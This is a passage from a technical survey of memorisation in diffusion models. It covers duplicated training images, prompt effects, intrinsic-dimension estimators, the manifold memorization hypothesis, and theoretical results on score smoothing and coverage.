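where p is the distribution without the repetition. If the repetition belongs to the true distribution, as with a logo that really is everywhere, p(B) includes it and reproducing the logo is not an excess.

When a training set contains duplicates, counting the training points near an image can overstate how well that region is covered. A hundred copies of one photograph add a hundred points to the count but give the model only one image to learn from. Merger and Goldt avoid this problem in their theory by assuming independent draws from a smooth density, which never repeat. On real data, the local count should include only distinct images.

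López Amado and colleagues repeated 64 CIFAR-10 images between 2 and 800 times each and trained a model on the full dataset. Copies of these images made up 33% of the model's samples. If the repeats were added to the usual 50,000 images, the 64 images made up only 20% of the training set, so the model overproduced them. Images that appeared once in the training set survived repeated denoising by the model up to a noise level of about 0.14. This limit rose to about 1.04 for images with 8 copies, but only to 1.43 for those with 800.

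The theory predicts this levelling off. If the nearest other training point is at distance d, the copies outweigh the rest at least up to a noise standard deviation of

d / √(2 ln(n/m))

For n = 50,000, increasing the number of copies from 1 to 100 raises this by only 32%, while doubling d doubles it. Once an image has a basin of attraction, more copies hardly widen it, but they make the sampler reach it more often.

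*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* attacked Stable Diffusion using the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images, generating 500 images per caption and looking for captions where at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. Pixel distance identified 94 copied training images, and including near-copies judged by eye raised the total to 109. Most had at least 100 duplicates, though the search targeted heavily duplicated images. Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. It also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images, none of which had a duplicate, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images.

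Duplication explains only part of the copying. When the team removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained a new model, the number of images they could extract fell only from 1,280 to 986.

### Prompts

The captions mattered at least as much as the duplicates. An image with 100 copies among Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images makes up less than one millionth of the training set. If the model reproduces that image in 10 of 500 samples for a given caption, its probability under that caption is 2%, more than 30,000 times its share of the training set.

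With a prompt c, only the training images that have that prompt matter. If n(c) images have it, the expected number in B is n(c) · p(B | c). On average this equals n times the probability that an image both lies in B and has the prompt c, so it can't exceed n · p(B), the expected number without a prompt. Fewer training images share a more specific prompt, so the expected number is lower. López Amado and colleagues describe the same effect as a change in weights, since a caption that favours one image affects the empirical score just as extra copies of that image would.

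*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies the extreme case in which only one training image is paired with the prompt. The empirical score for the prompt then points towards that image at every noise level. There is no collapse level, because the image is the sampler's only candidate from the start.

A model that fits such a prompt perfectly has q(B | c) = 1 for any ball B around the image, so the excess is 1/p(B | c). *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) recounts earlier findings that specific captions encourage copying and that uninformative ones do too, the latter from Gu and colleagues. These findings seem to conflict, but the formula for the excess helps to explain both. A random serial number on each image carries no information about its content, so p(B | c)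 is no larger than p(B) and the excess is very large. The title of a famous painting nearly determines the image, so p(B | c) is close to 1 and there is almost no excess. Most captions fall between these cases because they pick out one training image but would fit many others.

Kim and Lee trained U-Nets to restore 32,768 CelebA portraits from low-resolution versions, which served as prompts. Copying began in smaller networks when the prompts were more detailed. Even the largest network rarely copied when given 2-by-2-pixel prompts. The networks copied almost only when the prompt came from the training set. For new prompts, fewer than 0.2% of samples were copies in every setting but one, where 1.9% were.

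The samples for a new, detailed prompt had a different fault, which Kim and Lee call malign generalisation. They were new and matched the prompt, but were nearly identical to one another. Such a model puts too much probability in a small ball that contains no training point, so measuring distance to the training set would not reveal the fault.

Some of the extra copying with detailed prompts is legitimate, because the true distribution can be just as concentrated as the model's. Kim and Lee still count every close reproduction as memorisation, and they use the training loss to predict it. In their theory, when the prompt reveals part of the image exactly, the training loss relative to the true score's loss does not depend on how much is revealed. When the prompt is a noisy version of the whole image, the relative loss falls as the prompt gets less noisy, so in that case the model fits its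 training images more closely than the true distribution justifies.

### Are simple images safer?

Under the local account, simple and concentrated data such as handwritten digits should be less likely to be copied, and this held in the mixture of MNIST and CIFAR-10. But digits also have a low intrinsic dimension. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) estimates it at 7 to 12 for MNIST and 12 to 24 for CIFAR-10, using one nearest-neighbour method with different numbers of neighbours. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) treats low local intrinsic dimension as a sign of memorisation, and Osada cites reports that exact copies have an "anomalously low" local intrinsic dimension.

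Distinguishing the dimension of the true data from that of the model resolves the conflict. A low true dimension increases coverage. Suppose two kinds of image have equal numbers of training points and equal overall spread, but one has true dimension k = 12 and the other k = 24. A ball whose radius is half that spread holds about 2⁻¹² of the probability for the simpler kind and 2⁻²⁴ for the other, so the expected number of training points in such a ball is about 4,000 times higher for the simpler kind.

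Memorising an image lowers the model's dimension at that image. A model that returns exactly one photograph has dimension 0 there, whatever the dimension of real photographs. A model dimension of 10 is normal for a digit but suggests memorisation for a photograph that should have 24. A detector that used one cutoff for all images would flag digits that the model had learned well.

Ross and colleagues also call it memorisation when the model's dimension is low only because the true dimension is low. They have in mind a company that does not want its product to reproduce a trademark, however common the trademark is in the data. This is not copying under the excess definition, since q(B) equals p(B).

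Earlier work found that simple images are more prone to memorisation. Two features of simple images could explain this finding even if models copy unique simple images no more often than other unique images. New simple images, such as pictures of blue skies, lie close to old ones, so a fixed distance threshold flags them as copies. Many simple images are also heavily duplicated in the training data. Product pictures, logos and posters made up 31% of the images that a 2023 attack extracted from Stable Diffusion.

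## Lost directions: when the model's dimension is too low

A model can memorise some features of its training photographs and vary others. Trained on the mug photographs, it might reproduce only the angles in its training set but vary the lamp's brightness freely. Its samples would then lie on separate lines within the two-dimensional manifold. As the radius r of a ball around a training photograph shrinks, the model's probability in the ball would fall in proportion to r, while the true probability falls in proportion to r².

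### A point, a line and a plane

Scale the mug's angle and the lamp's brightness so that each runs from 0 to 1, and suppose that the photographs fill this unit square evenly. A ball of radius r then has a true probability of p(B) = πr². Now compare three models trained on n = 1,000 photographs:

- The point model stores each photograph. A ball around one of them holds 1/n from that photograph, plus about p(B) from the others.
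- The line model stores each photograph's angle and spreads its share of the probability over all brightnesses. The line through the ball's centre contributes 2r/n, and the other lines about p(B).
- The plane model varies both and matches the true distribution.

| Model | Its dimension at a training photograph | q(B)/p(B) at r = 0.01 | At r = 0.001 | At r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0 | 4.2 | 319 | 31,800 |
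| Line | 1 | 1.06 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Plane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model has dimension k′ at x, the ratio q(B)/p(B) is proportional to r^(k′ − k) for small r. When k′ < k, the ratio grows without limit as r shrinks. Ross and colleagues use this to prove that a model with k′ < k at a training point produces (λ, γ)-copies of that point for every λ and γ, with probability approaching 1 as the number of samples grows.

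That number can be large. The line model's ratio reaches λ = 20 only at a radius of 0.00003, and the balls of that radius around all 1,000 photographs hold 0.007% of the model's samples, although every sample has the angle of some training photograph. Ball mass is therefore a poorer measure of this kind of memorisation than dimension. Dimension can also be used to detect the generator that applies a colour filter to its training images, because that generator has dimension 0 at each of its outputs.

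### The manifold memorization hypothesis

Ross and colleagues propose that a model memorises x when its learned manifold contains x but has too low a dimension there. They call this the manifold memorization hypothesis and distinguish two causes. In overfitting-driven memorisation, the learned manifold's dimension k′ is below the true dimension k. In data-driven memorisation, the model has the right dimension, but the data hardly vary at x.

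More data or a better-suited network can reduce overfitting, but neither helps with data-driven memorisation, where the model is already correct and the developer has to change the data. Comparing the model's likelihood on training and test data can't reveal this kind of memorisation either, because the model isn't overfitting.

Exact duplicates belong to the data-driven kind in this scheme. Ross and colleagues prove that independent draws can repeat exactly only at a point that has positive true probability, where the true dimension is 0. But a web crawl that collects the same photograph from a hundred pages doesn't draw independently. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) treats duplication as sampling bias and removes it from the data-driven category. It doesn't regard the rest of the category as undesirable memorisation, because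 those data have little variation of their own. This brings the hypothesis close to the excess definition, under which a correct model copies nothing.

### Reading the dimension from the score

We can find a trained model's directions from its score, which is much steeper off the manifold than along it. If we add noise of variance t to a training image x, the score along a direction in which the data have variance s² is t/(s² + t) times as strong as it is off the manifold. For s = 1 and √t = 0.01, that factor is about one ten-thousandth.

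Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, turn this into an estimator, which later papers call the normal bundle method:

1. Make 4D noisy versions of x at a low noise level and compute the model's score at each.
2. Put the score vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of D perpendicular directions.
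3. Sort the singular values and find the largest drop. The number of values after the drop is the estimated dimension.

The mug should give 3,070 large singular values and two small ones, while a stored image should give 3,072 large ones. A direction in which the data vary much less than the noise also looks like a direction off the manifold, so the method measures dimension at the scale of the noise.

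For spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, the method estimated the dimensions as 11 and 51. For artificial images with 100 degrees of freedom, it gave 98, while a nearest-neighbour method gave 35 to 40. It also gives separate estimates at different points. When the data came from two spheres of dimension 10 and 30, it gave 10 or 31 depending on the starting point. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) collects such estimates in a histogram and takes each peak as the dimension of one part of the data.

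The normal bundle method is expensive. An image the size of CIFAR-10's needs 12,288 evaluations of the network, and the cost of the singular values grows as D³. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, propose a much cheaper estimator, FLIPD, based on how the density changes with the noise. At a point x on the manifold, the density of the noised data comes from clean data within a distance of about √t. The probability there is proportional to (√t)ᵏ, and the noise spreads it over a volume proportional to (√t)ᴰ. So the log-density at x changes with the logarithm of √t at a rate of k − D. The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density spreads under noise, gives this rate from the score at a single noise level:

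k ≈ D + t · (Δ log pₜ(x) + ‖∇ log pₜ(x)‖²)

Here Δ log pₜ is the sum of the second derivatives of log pₜ in all D directions, and it can be estimated with a few random probes of the network.

Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, work out what FLIPD gives for the empirical score:

Σᵢ wᵢ(x, t) · ‖xᵢ − x‖² / t

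This is the weighted average squared distance from x to the training points, in units of the noise variance. If x is itself a training point, its own term is zero. Let M be the combined weight of the other training points divided by the weight of x. If those points are spread evenly over k dimensions, each contributes k on average, and the estimate is about

k · M / (1 + M)

At a training point x, the estimate is close to k when M is large, equals k/2 when M = 1 (the onset of attraction at x), and approaches 0 once x outweighs the other training points. For k = 20, it drops from 90% to 10% of k while √t falls by only a fifth. At a point outside the training set, the estimate for the empirical score instead grows without limit as the noise falls, because even the nearest training point is many noise lengths away.

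### Where the estimates fail

Osada tested both methods on manifolds of known dimension in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The table gives the average error, in dimensions, of each method and of a third estimator that Osada proposes.

| True manifold | Normal bundle | FLIPD | Osada's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 900 | 2,171 | 8 | 12 |
| Dimension 900, nonlinear | 2,171 | 783 | 19 |
| Dimensions 10, 80 and 200 | 2,949 | 256 | 5 |
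| Dimensions 10, 80 and 200, nonlinear | 2,986 | 1,241 | 5 |

An error of exactly 2,171 on a 900-dimensional manifold suggests that the normal bundle method returned 3,071 every time, as it would if the largest drop always came right after the first singular value. The error may therefore come more from the rule for choosing the drop than from the score.

FLIPD has a different weakness. It computes k as a small difference between two large numbers. With D = 3,072 and k = 35, the second derivatives contribute −3,037 and the formula adds 3,072. If the network makes the score 1% too steep off the manifold, the estimate falls from 35 to about 5. Osada's estimator avoids this by counting flat directions instead of adding up the steepness of every direction. It applies a filter to each direction's steepness that returns nearly 1 for a flat direction and nearly 0 for a steep one, so a small error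 in steepness hardly changes the count.

Kamkari and colleagues found that FLIPD's values on real images depend on the network's architecture and are sometimes negative with U-Nets. The ranking of images by FLIPD is more stable and agrees with how well each image compresses as a PNG file. A low value for one image therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's values for other images.

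### Tests from a circle to Stable Diffusion

Ross and colleagues began with data of known dimension in the plane. The true distribution put some probability on a circle and some on the single point at its centre. One of the 100 training points happened to lie alone on a sparse part of the circle. The trained model reproduced both the centre and this isolated point, and FLIPD gave a dimension near 0 at both. The true dimension is 0 at the centre but 1 at the isolated point, so the model had overfitted there.

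For CIFAR-10, they generated 50,000 images from a diffusion model and 50,000 from a generative adversarial network. They inspected by hand the images that most closely matched training images, just under 600 from the diffusion model and just under 500 from the adversarial network, and sorted them into exact copies, partial copies (such as the same car in another colour) and non-copies. In both models, the copies tended to have lower dimension.

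To tell whether the data or overfitting caused the copying, they also estimated the dimension of the data around each matched training image from the variation among its neighbours in the training set. This dimension was low for images that the models copied exactly, which suggests that the data were the cause. For partial copies, it was about the same as for images that were not copied, but the adversarial network's own dimension was lower, which suggests overfitting.

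The estimates can't show directly that k′ is below k, because the estimation settings partly determine their levels. For the diffusion model, Ross and colleagues treated the lowest 10% of singular values as small, which fixes the average estimate at about 307, whatever the true dimension is. The adversarial network has no score, so they counted the directions in which its output responds to changes in its random input, but a similar 10% cutoff fixes that average too. The estimate for the data used at most 100 neighbours, so it could never exceed 100. Only the rankings of the estimates are therefore informative. The data estimate also uses a smaller neighbourhood when very close neighbours exist, which makes it sensitive to the thousands of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. Some of the exact copies may have a low "true" dimension because they are repeated in the data.

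Ross and colleagues compared 86 training images that Stable Diffusion v1.5 was known to reproduce with 4,251 others. FLIPD gave lower dimensions for the reproduced images, with or without their captions. An older measure, the size of the difference between the scores with and without the caption, gave the strongest signal, but it requires the caption, whereas FLIPD can be used without one. The comparison set included 251 drawings of game monsters that were simpler than the reproduced images, judging by their PNG files, but still had higher estimated dimensions, so simplicity does not explain the result. No estimator of the true dimension could handle images this large, so the test does not distinguish overfitting from data-driven memorisation.

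The same measurements can help to reduce copying. Ross and colleagues calculated which words in a prompt lowered the dimension most and had GPT-4 rephrase the caption to change those words. For "The Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai", the model then produced a different picture. Over many prompts, changing more words made the pictures less similar to the training image, but also a worse match for the original prompt. Choosing words by their effect on dimension worked better than choosing them at random, and about as well as choosing them by the caption's effect on the score.

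Raising the dimension directly was less successful. When Ross and colleagues adjusted the prompt's internal representation to maximise FLIPD, the pictures filled with chaotic texture. A model can gain directions in which real images do not vary, so raising the dimension helps only if the new directions lie along the true manifold.

### Which directions vanish first

The empirical score can lose its directions gradually. Seo and colleagues give the matrix of its rates of change, the Jacobian, as

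−I/t + C/t²

where I is the identity matrix and C is the covariance matrix of the training points, each counted with its weight wᵢ(x, t). If only six training points have appreciable weight at x, C is nonzero in at most five directions. In every other direction the score is as steep as it is off the manifold. When one point has all the weight, C is zero and no direction is left.

In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) studied which directions the model loses first. Their artificial data vary in 7 of 30 dimensions, with variance 1 in two directions and 0.3 in the other five. They computed the singular values of the Jacobian at the origin, sorted them, and looked for gaps between large and small values as the noise level fell.

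With enough data, a gap first separated two small values from the rest, when only the two strong directions stood out from the noise. A later gap separated seven, the correct dimension. With less data, the gap at seven then closed and one opened at five. The true score can't produce a gap at five, because it is always flatter along the two strong directions than along the five faint ones. A network trained on 500 points and the exact empirical score of 1,000 points both showed this sequence. With still less data, the network's gap at five appeared without one at seven before it.

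Achilli and colleagues conclude that the model memorises the strong directions first and the faint ones later. In mug photographs where turning the mug changes more pixels than dimming the lamp, the angle would freeze first, as in the line model. They support this with a formula for the noise variance at which the empirical score at a position x starts to depend on only a few training points:

t_c(x)² = (½ Σᵢ sᵢ⁴ + Σᵢ xᵢ² sᵢ²) / (2 ln n)

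Here sᵢ² is the variance of the data in direction i. Moving away from the origin along a strong direction raises this level more than moving the same distance along a faint one.

The formula is an approximation for noise much stronger than the data, and the order reverses at low noise. In the exact equation behind it, xᵢ² has the weight sᵢ²/(t + sᵢ²)², which increases with sᵢ² only while sᵢ² is below t. For 1,000 points of the artificial data, the exact equation gives t_c ≈ 0.025 at the origin, which is far below both variances and gives a faint direction three times the weight of a strong one. The evidence for the order therefore comes mainly from the gaps. A gap that leaves five singular values matches the number of faint directions, but the values alone don't identify the directions.

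Achilli and colleagues estimated the dimension at a very low noise level for networks trained on real images, using 38 subsets of each dataset that ranged from two images to the full set. The results followed the same pattern for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits) and churches from LSUN. The dimension was stable with about 10,000 images or more, declined smoothly between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero with fewer. In the middle range, generated CIFAR-10 and church images looked foggy and less saturated, and the team suspects that the lost dimensions caused this. The portraits showed no clear sign of this effect.

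The empirical score would have dimension 0 at the training images for all of these dataset sizes, since the noise is far smaller than the distance between images. The stable dimension at large n is therefore good evidence that the networks had stopped following the empirical score. The smooth decline is weaker evidence that single images lose their directions one by one, because the average dimension would also fall smoothly if each image collapsed suddenly but some collapsed at larger n than others. A histogram of dimensions at individual images would distinguish these two cases. The estimator's settings also differ between datasets, so the estimated dimensions can't be compared across them.

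Directions also change during a single sampling run. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* tracked the Jacobian of a network trained on 4,096 CelebA portraits. At intermediate noise, one singular value rose far above the rest, and at low noise the others rose to a similar size. Both changes were stronger in runs that ended in a memorised portrait. After the first rise, small disturbances affected the outcome less.

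The Jacobian of the empirical score would behave this way if two training images shared the weight. If their weights are equal and they are a distance L apart, C has one nonzero eigenvalue, in the direction of the line between them, and the Jacobian along that line is −1/t + L²/(4t²). For small t, this is much larger in magnitude than the −1/t in the other directions. Once one image has all the weight, C vanishes and the Jacobian is −1/t in every direction. A nearly uniform spectrum at the end of sampling therefore suggests that the model has no free directions left.

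### When the true dimension is unknown

The hypothesis compares k′ with k, but nobody knows k for real images, and published estimates for the same handwritten digits differ tenfold. Seo and colleagues show why more careful estimation may not settle the matter. They consider the dimension that FLIPD would find from the true score at noise level √t, which differs from k by an error of order t. For any method that estimates this quantity from n data points, the worst-case squared error is at least of order

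1 / (n · t^(k/2))

which is roughly 1 divided by the expected count in a ball of radius √t. This applies equally to methods that train a network first. The proof covers only noise levels at which the expected count is large. Memorisation shows at lower levels, where a typical training point has no neighbours within reach and the data say almost nothing about the true dimension. One has to assume that the dimension measured at a coarser scale still holds, which is the same assumption that the detector of Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes when it extrapolates p(B) to small balls.

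One response is to compare images within one model, without using k. Ross and colleagues divide the dimension estimate for each CIFAR-10 image by the size of its PNG file, so that a simple image, such as a plain sky, is not mistaken for a memorised one. This separated copies from other images slightly better than the undivided estimates did. But file size measures complexity at the scale of single pixels, so fine noise can make a simple image hard to compress.

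The experiments in *Losing dimensions* suggest another reference, the stable value that the same kind of network reaches on a large training set. If an estimator is always 30 too low, the error cancels when the two networks are compared. But this comparison requires a much larger sample of the same kind of data, which a developer who has already trained on all the available data does not have.

The most direct way to test whether a model has memorised a single image would be to compare it with a second model trained on the same data without that image. If the dimension at the image is low in both models, the image is probably simple, or a near-duplicate remains in the data. If it is low only in the model trained on the image, that model has memorised it, and we can conclude this without knowing the true dimension.

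## How an imperfect score spreads probability along the manifold

A model that copies nothing must follow a score that differs from the empirical one. But most errors in the score would produce bad images rather than new ones. Errors are harmless only if they move samples along the manifold instead of off it, but the structure of the score near the manifold makes this likely.

### A strong pull and weak detail

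Let m(x) be the point of the manifold nearest to x. It is unique as long as x is closer to the manifold than a distance called the reach. A sphere of radius 1 has reach 1, and a surface that bends sharply or nearly touches itself has a smaller one. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, consider a smooth manifold without edges and a smooth, positive density f. They prove that, within half the reach and at low noise,

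∇ log pₜ(x) = (m(x) − x)/t + terms that stay bounded as t → 0

The bounded terms contain the gradient of log f and a correction for curvature. All the information in the score about which images are common is in these terms. The pull towards the surface grows like 1/t at any fixed distance from it.

Suppose k = 20, D = 3,072 and the noise has standard deviation 0.01. A noisy image lies about 0.55 from the manifold, and the pull has a strength of about 5,500. If the density changes by a factor of e over a distance of 1, the density part has a strength of 1. An error of 10 in the network's score is ten times as large as the density part and hides it completely. But the network's best guess at the clean image is x plus t times the score, where t is the noise variance, 0.0001, so the error moves the guess by only 0.001.

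Copying requires a much larger error. The empirical score pulls towards the nearest training point xᵢ instead of m(x), so it differs from the true score by (xᵢ − m(x))/t, which also grows like 1/t. If xᵢ is 0.5 away along the manifold and t = 10⁻⁴, the difference is 5,000, nearly as strong as the pull itself. An error that grows like 1/t can move samples far along its direction, while one that grows more slowly blurs the density but leaves samples near where they would have landed.

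### Reaching the manifold with a poor score

Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data*, deliberately added errors to every step of a sampler for two interleaved half-circles. Even with large errors, the samples shifted along the curves and hardly left them. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq prove that very small errors change the density at a point in proportion to the density already there, so an empty region stays empty. Their condition for this robustness is that the directions in which small disturbances grow most are tangent to the data. A strong pull towards the data produces that alignment.

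*Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (Alieva, Iyer and colleagues, November 2026) removed the restriction to small errors. The error in the score is assumed to be everywhere at most a fixed fraction of the true score's length. If that fraction is below one half, samples from the usual sampler with random noise reach the manifold exactly in the limit of zero noise. Their distance from it shrinks like √t, up to a logarithmic factor.

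The time steps can be coarse as well. If each step multiplies the noise variance by the same factor, the distance falls exponentially with the number of steps for any relative error below 100%. If each step halves the variance and the relative error is 50%, the guaranteed average decrease is just under 11% per step. The hard part of the proof concerns places with no unique nearest point, such as the centre of a sphere. At high noise the score pushes samples towards the average of the data, which is often close to such a place. Alieva and colleagues therefore had to show that the sampler rarely lands near enough to get stuck.

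Support recovery results do not establish that the samples have the right distribution along the manifold, and their assumption allows a model that only copies training points. With D = 3,072, a 10% relative error permits an extra push of about 5.5/√t. If that push points along the manifold to the nearest training point, it can move a sample a total distance of 11√t between noise level t and the end of sampling. This distance is 1.1 when the noise standard deviation starts at 0.1, and the remaining random noise is too weak to undo the move. Support recovery can therefore explain why samples from a rough model look realistic, but not why they are new.

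### Smoothing the score

A diffusion model generates new samples along the manifold only if the error in its score weakens the pull towards individual training points but preserves the pull towards the manifold. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, show that smoothing the empirical score has this effect. They replace the score at x with its average over points x + σξ, where ξ is random noise and σ is the width of the smoothing. This is a simple model of a network that cannot reproduce sharp changes in the empirical score.

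The average of a gradient is the gradient of the average, so smoothing the score smooths the logarithm of the density. On a flat manifold, the log-density of the noised training set splits into two parts:

log p̂ₜ(x) = log Σᵢ exp(−‖m(x) − xᵢ‖²/2t) − ‖x − m(x)‖²/2t + constant

The first part depends only on the position along the manifold, and the second only on the distance from it. Averaging the second part over the noise adds a constant, (D − k)σ², to the squared distance, which doesn't change the gradient. The pull towards the manifold therefore stays the same, and only the part along the manifold becomes smoother.

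A kernel density estimate smooths the density itself, so a wider kernel spreads probability in all directions. With D = 3,072 and k = 20, a kernel of width 0.1 puts samples about 5.5 away from the manifold.

With the two training points at −1 and +1 and t = 0.01, the unsmoothed density at their midpoint is about 4 × 10⁻²² of its value at the training points. Smoothing the score with σ = 0.5 moves the two peaks to ±0.94 and raises the density at the midpoint to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ of the peak value. Above σ = 0.8, the density has a single peak at the midpoint, and the training points become improbable.

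But the smoothed log-density is still proportional to 1/t at low noise. At t = 0.001 with σ = 0.5, the midpoint falls back to about 10⁻⁴⁸ of the peak value. Smoothing by a fixed amount fills the gaps only if the sampler also stops before the noise reaches zero. Farghly and colleagues do stop it early, and they prove a lower bound on the density between training points. (They comment that the bound is useful when the noise at stopping is small, but in their formula less noise makes it weaker.)

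On a curved manifold the separation is only approximate. The theorem bounds the difference between ordinary smoothing and smoothing purely along the manifold, provided that smoothing changes the distance to the manifold by less than 1/96 of the reach. Equal smoothing in all directions changes that distance by about σ√(D − k). For image data with k = 20, σ would have to be below 0.0002 of the reach, which is far less than the spacing between training points. In high dimension, the theorem therefore applies only to smoothing that already acts mostly along the manifold, and it does not establish whether a network smooths this way.

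Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. They trained a network to compress handwritten digits to 32 numbers, then generated new images from the smoothed empirical score of 100 images of the digit 4. As σ grew, the samples changed from exact copies into new fours, while samples from a kernel density estimate quickly stopped looking like digits. Some of the smoothed model's samples moved closer to fours outside the training set, whereas the kernel estimate's samples moved away from real fours as fast as from the training images.

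On a circle, increasing the smoothing parameter σ first improved the fit to the true distribution and then worsened it. With data from a wavy circle, light smoothing reproduced the waves, heavier smoothing gave a plain circle, and still heavier smoothing put everything at the centre. Each of these shapes is a possible interpretation of the same few points, so the smoothing partly determines which manifold the model generates.

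### One step at the end

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces*, obtain new samples from the empirical score itself, with no training and no smoothing. They run the usual sampler, stop at noise variance t, and finish with one large step:

x̂ = x + t · ∇ log p̂ₜ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x, t) · xᵢ

The final step is called an inertia step because it holds the direction of the score fixed for the rest of the reverse process. By Tweedie's formula, the result is a weighted average of training points.

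Before the step, x is a training point plus noise. The noise component pointing off the manifold nearly cancels out of the weights, as it does in the collapse calculation. The component along the manifold changes which training points are near x, and their weighted average lands close to where that component moved the original point. Lyu and colleagues prove that the output is nearly a training point moved along the manifold by Gaussian noise. The output's distribution is therefore approximately a kernel density estimate on the manifold, and computing it doesn't require knowing where the manifold is.

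The error is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the model's distribution and the true one, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. With n training points and intrinsic dimension k, stopping at a noise standard deviation of n^(−1/(k+4)) gives an error of order n^(−2/(k+4)), whatever the ambient dimension D. A model that only reproduces its training points has an error of order n^(−1/k), which is larger when k is at least 5.

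The test used random four-dimensional rotations, which form a manifold with k = 6. As n grew from 256 to 16,384, the errors of the two methods fell at close to the predicted rates, with exponents of −0.2 and −0.167. Increasing D from 16 to 512 made hardly any difference.

A small Wasserstein distance limits copying, whereas support recovery does not. For k = 20, only a millionth of the true probability lies within half the spacing of a training point. To match the true distribution, nearly all the probability that a model puts in copies would therefore have to move at least that far. The copied fraction is at most about twice the error divided by the spacing, which is 2 · n^(−1/30) if all constants are 1. This bound falls below 10% only when n exceeds 10³⁹.

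The recommended stopping level also does not guarantee new samples at realistic n. If the sampler has already collapsed onto one training point, the average has a single term and the step returns that point. For data of standard deviation 1 with k = 20 and n = 50,000, collapse occurs at a noise level of 0.72, before the sampler reaches the recommended level of n^(−1/(k+4)) = 0.64. The sampler would have to stop earlier than the formula suggests, which would cause more blurring. Each sample also requires a pass over the whole training set.

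### Coverage

Smoothing and the inertia step both alter the empirical score by design. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, instead study a network that learns the score badly at low noise. They argue that such a network can find the manifold much faster than it could learn the distribution on it.

They measure success by coverage. Let B be the set of points within distance δ of a point y, measured along the manifold. Thicken B by α in the directions off the manifold, because the model's samples will not lie exactly on it. A model q covers the true distribution p at scale δ if, for every y on the manifold,

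q(thickened B) ≥ c · p(B)

where the constant c > 0 does not depend on n. The training set has no coverage at scales below the spacing, since some balls of that size contain no training point. A model that covers p at a finer scale must have put probability where there were no data.

Shen and colleagues prove that the model approximates a surrogate rather than p itself. To construct it, they start by adding Gaussian noise of a fixed variance t₀ to the true distribution and moving every noisy point to the nearest point of the manifold. This blurs the distribution along the manifold, which removes fine detail but still gives every region a fair share of probability. The surrogate is this blurred distribution with the network's learned projection in place of the exact one.

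The results assume that the manifold is closed, connected and has no edge, that its reach has a known lower bound, and that the density lies between two positive constants. The density need not be smooth, which is an advantage over theories of estimating the whole distribution, where the rates depend on the density's smoothness. The rates here depend on β, the number of derivatives the manifold has.

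The rest of the argument treats two ranges of noise separately.

Above t₀, they assume that the network nearly minimises the training loss, so it follows the empirical score. This is harmless once n is large, because the bumps around the training points are wide and overlap. They prove that the squared Hellinger distance H² between the noised training set and the noised true distribution is at most of order (log n)/n, where H² between two densities a and b is the integral of (√a − √b)². The model's final output is then equally close to the surrogate, apart from a term for imperfect training.

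Below t₀, the analysis restricts the score to the form −∇η(x)/t, where η behaves like half the squared distance to some smooth k-dimensional surface through all the training points. The training loss may exceed the minimum over this class by up to a constant divided by t. In this range the sampler is deterministic and follows the score to the surface, so it acts approximately as a projection.

The learned surface lies within about n^(−β/k) of the true manifold, but the point on it nearest to a given point can be off by the square root of that. If the given point is at distance d from the manifold, moving a short way a along the manifold from the nearest point adds only about a²/(2d) to the distance, so a small error in distance allows a much larger error in position. Taking the square root again bounds how far the whole sampling run can move a point along the manifold, and this gives the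 coverage scale.

The table gives these quantities for k = 20, β = 8 and a million training points, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Quantity | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | n^(−1/k) | 0.50 |
| Distance between learned surface and manifold | n^(−β/k) | 0.004 |
| Error in the nearest point | n^(−β/(2k)) | 0.063 |
| Coverage scale | n^(−β/(4k)) | 0.25 |

The coverage scale is finer than the spacing whenever β is above 4. Shen and colleagues did not try to improve the factor 4 in the exponent.

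### Does coverage rule out copying?

Coverage does not rule out copying. Suppose a model draws a new point from the true distribution half the time and returns a training point the other half. It gives every ball at least half its true probability, so it has coverage at every scale with c = 1/2, but half its outputs are copies. With c = 0.01, 99% of the outputs could be copies. Coverage is a lower bound on the ball mass q(B), but copying puts excess mass near the training points, so limiting it requires an upper bound.

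Closeness in Hellinger distance could supply one. Let U be the union of small balls around all the training points, and write u for the surrogate. For any set, the square roots of its probabilities under two distributions differ by at most H, so

q(U) ≤ (√u(U) + H)²

For k = 20 and balls of half the spacing, the true probability of U is at most one in a million. Suppose the same bound holds for the surrogate and H² = (ln n)/n. With a million training points, at most 0.002% of the model's samples would fall in U. If imperfect training raised H² to 0.01, the limit would be 1%, which would still be a strong guarantee against copying.

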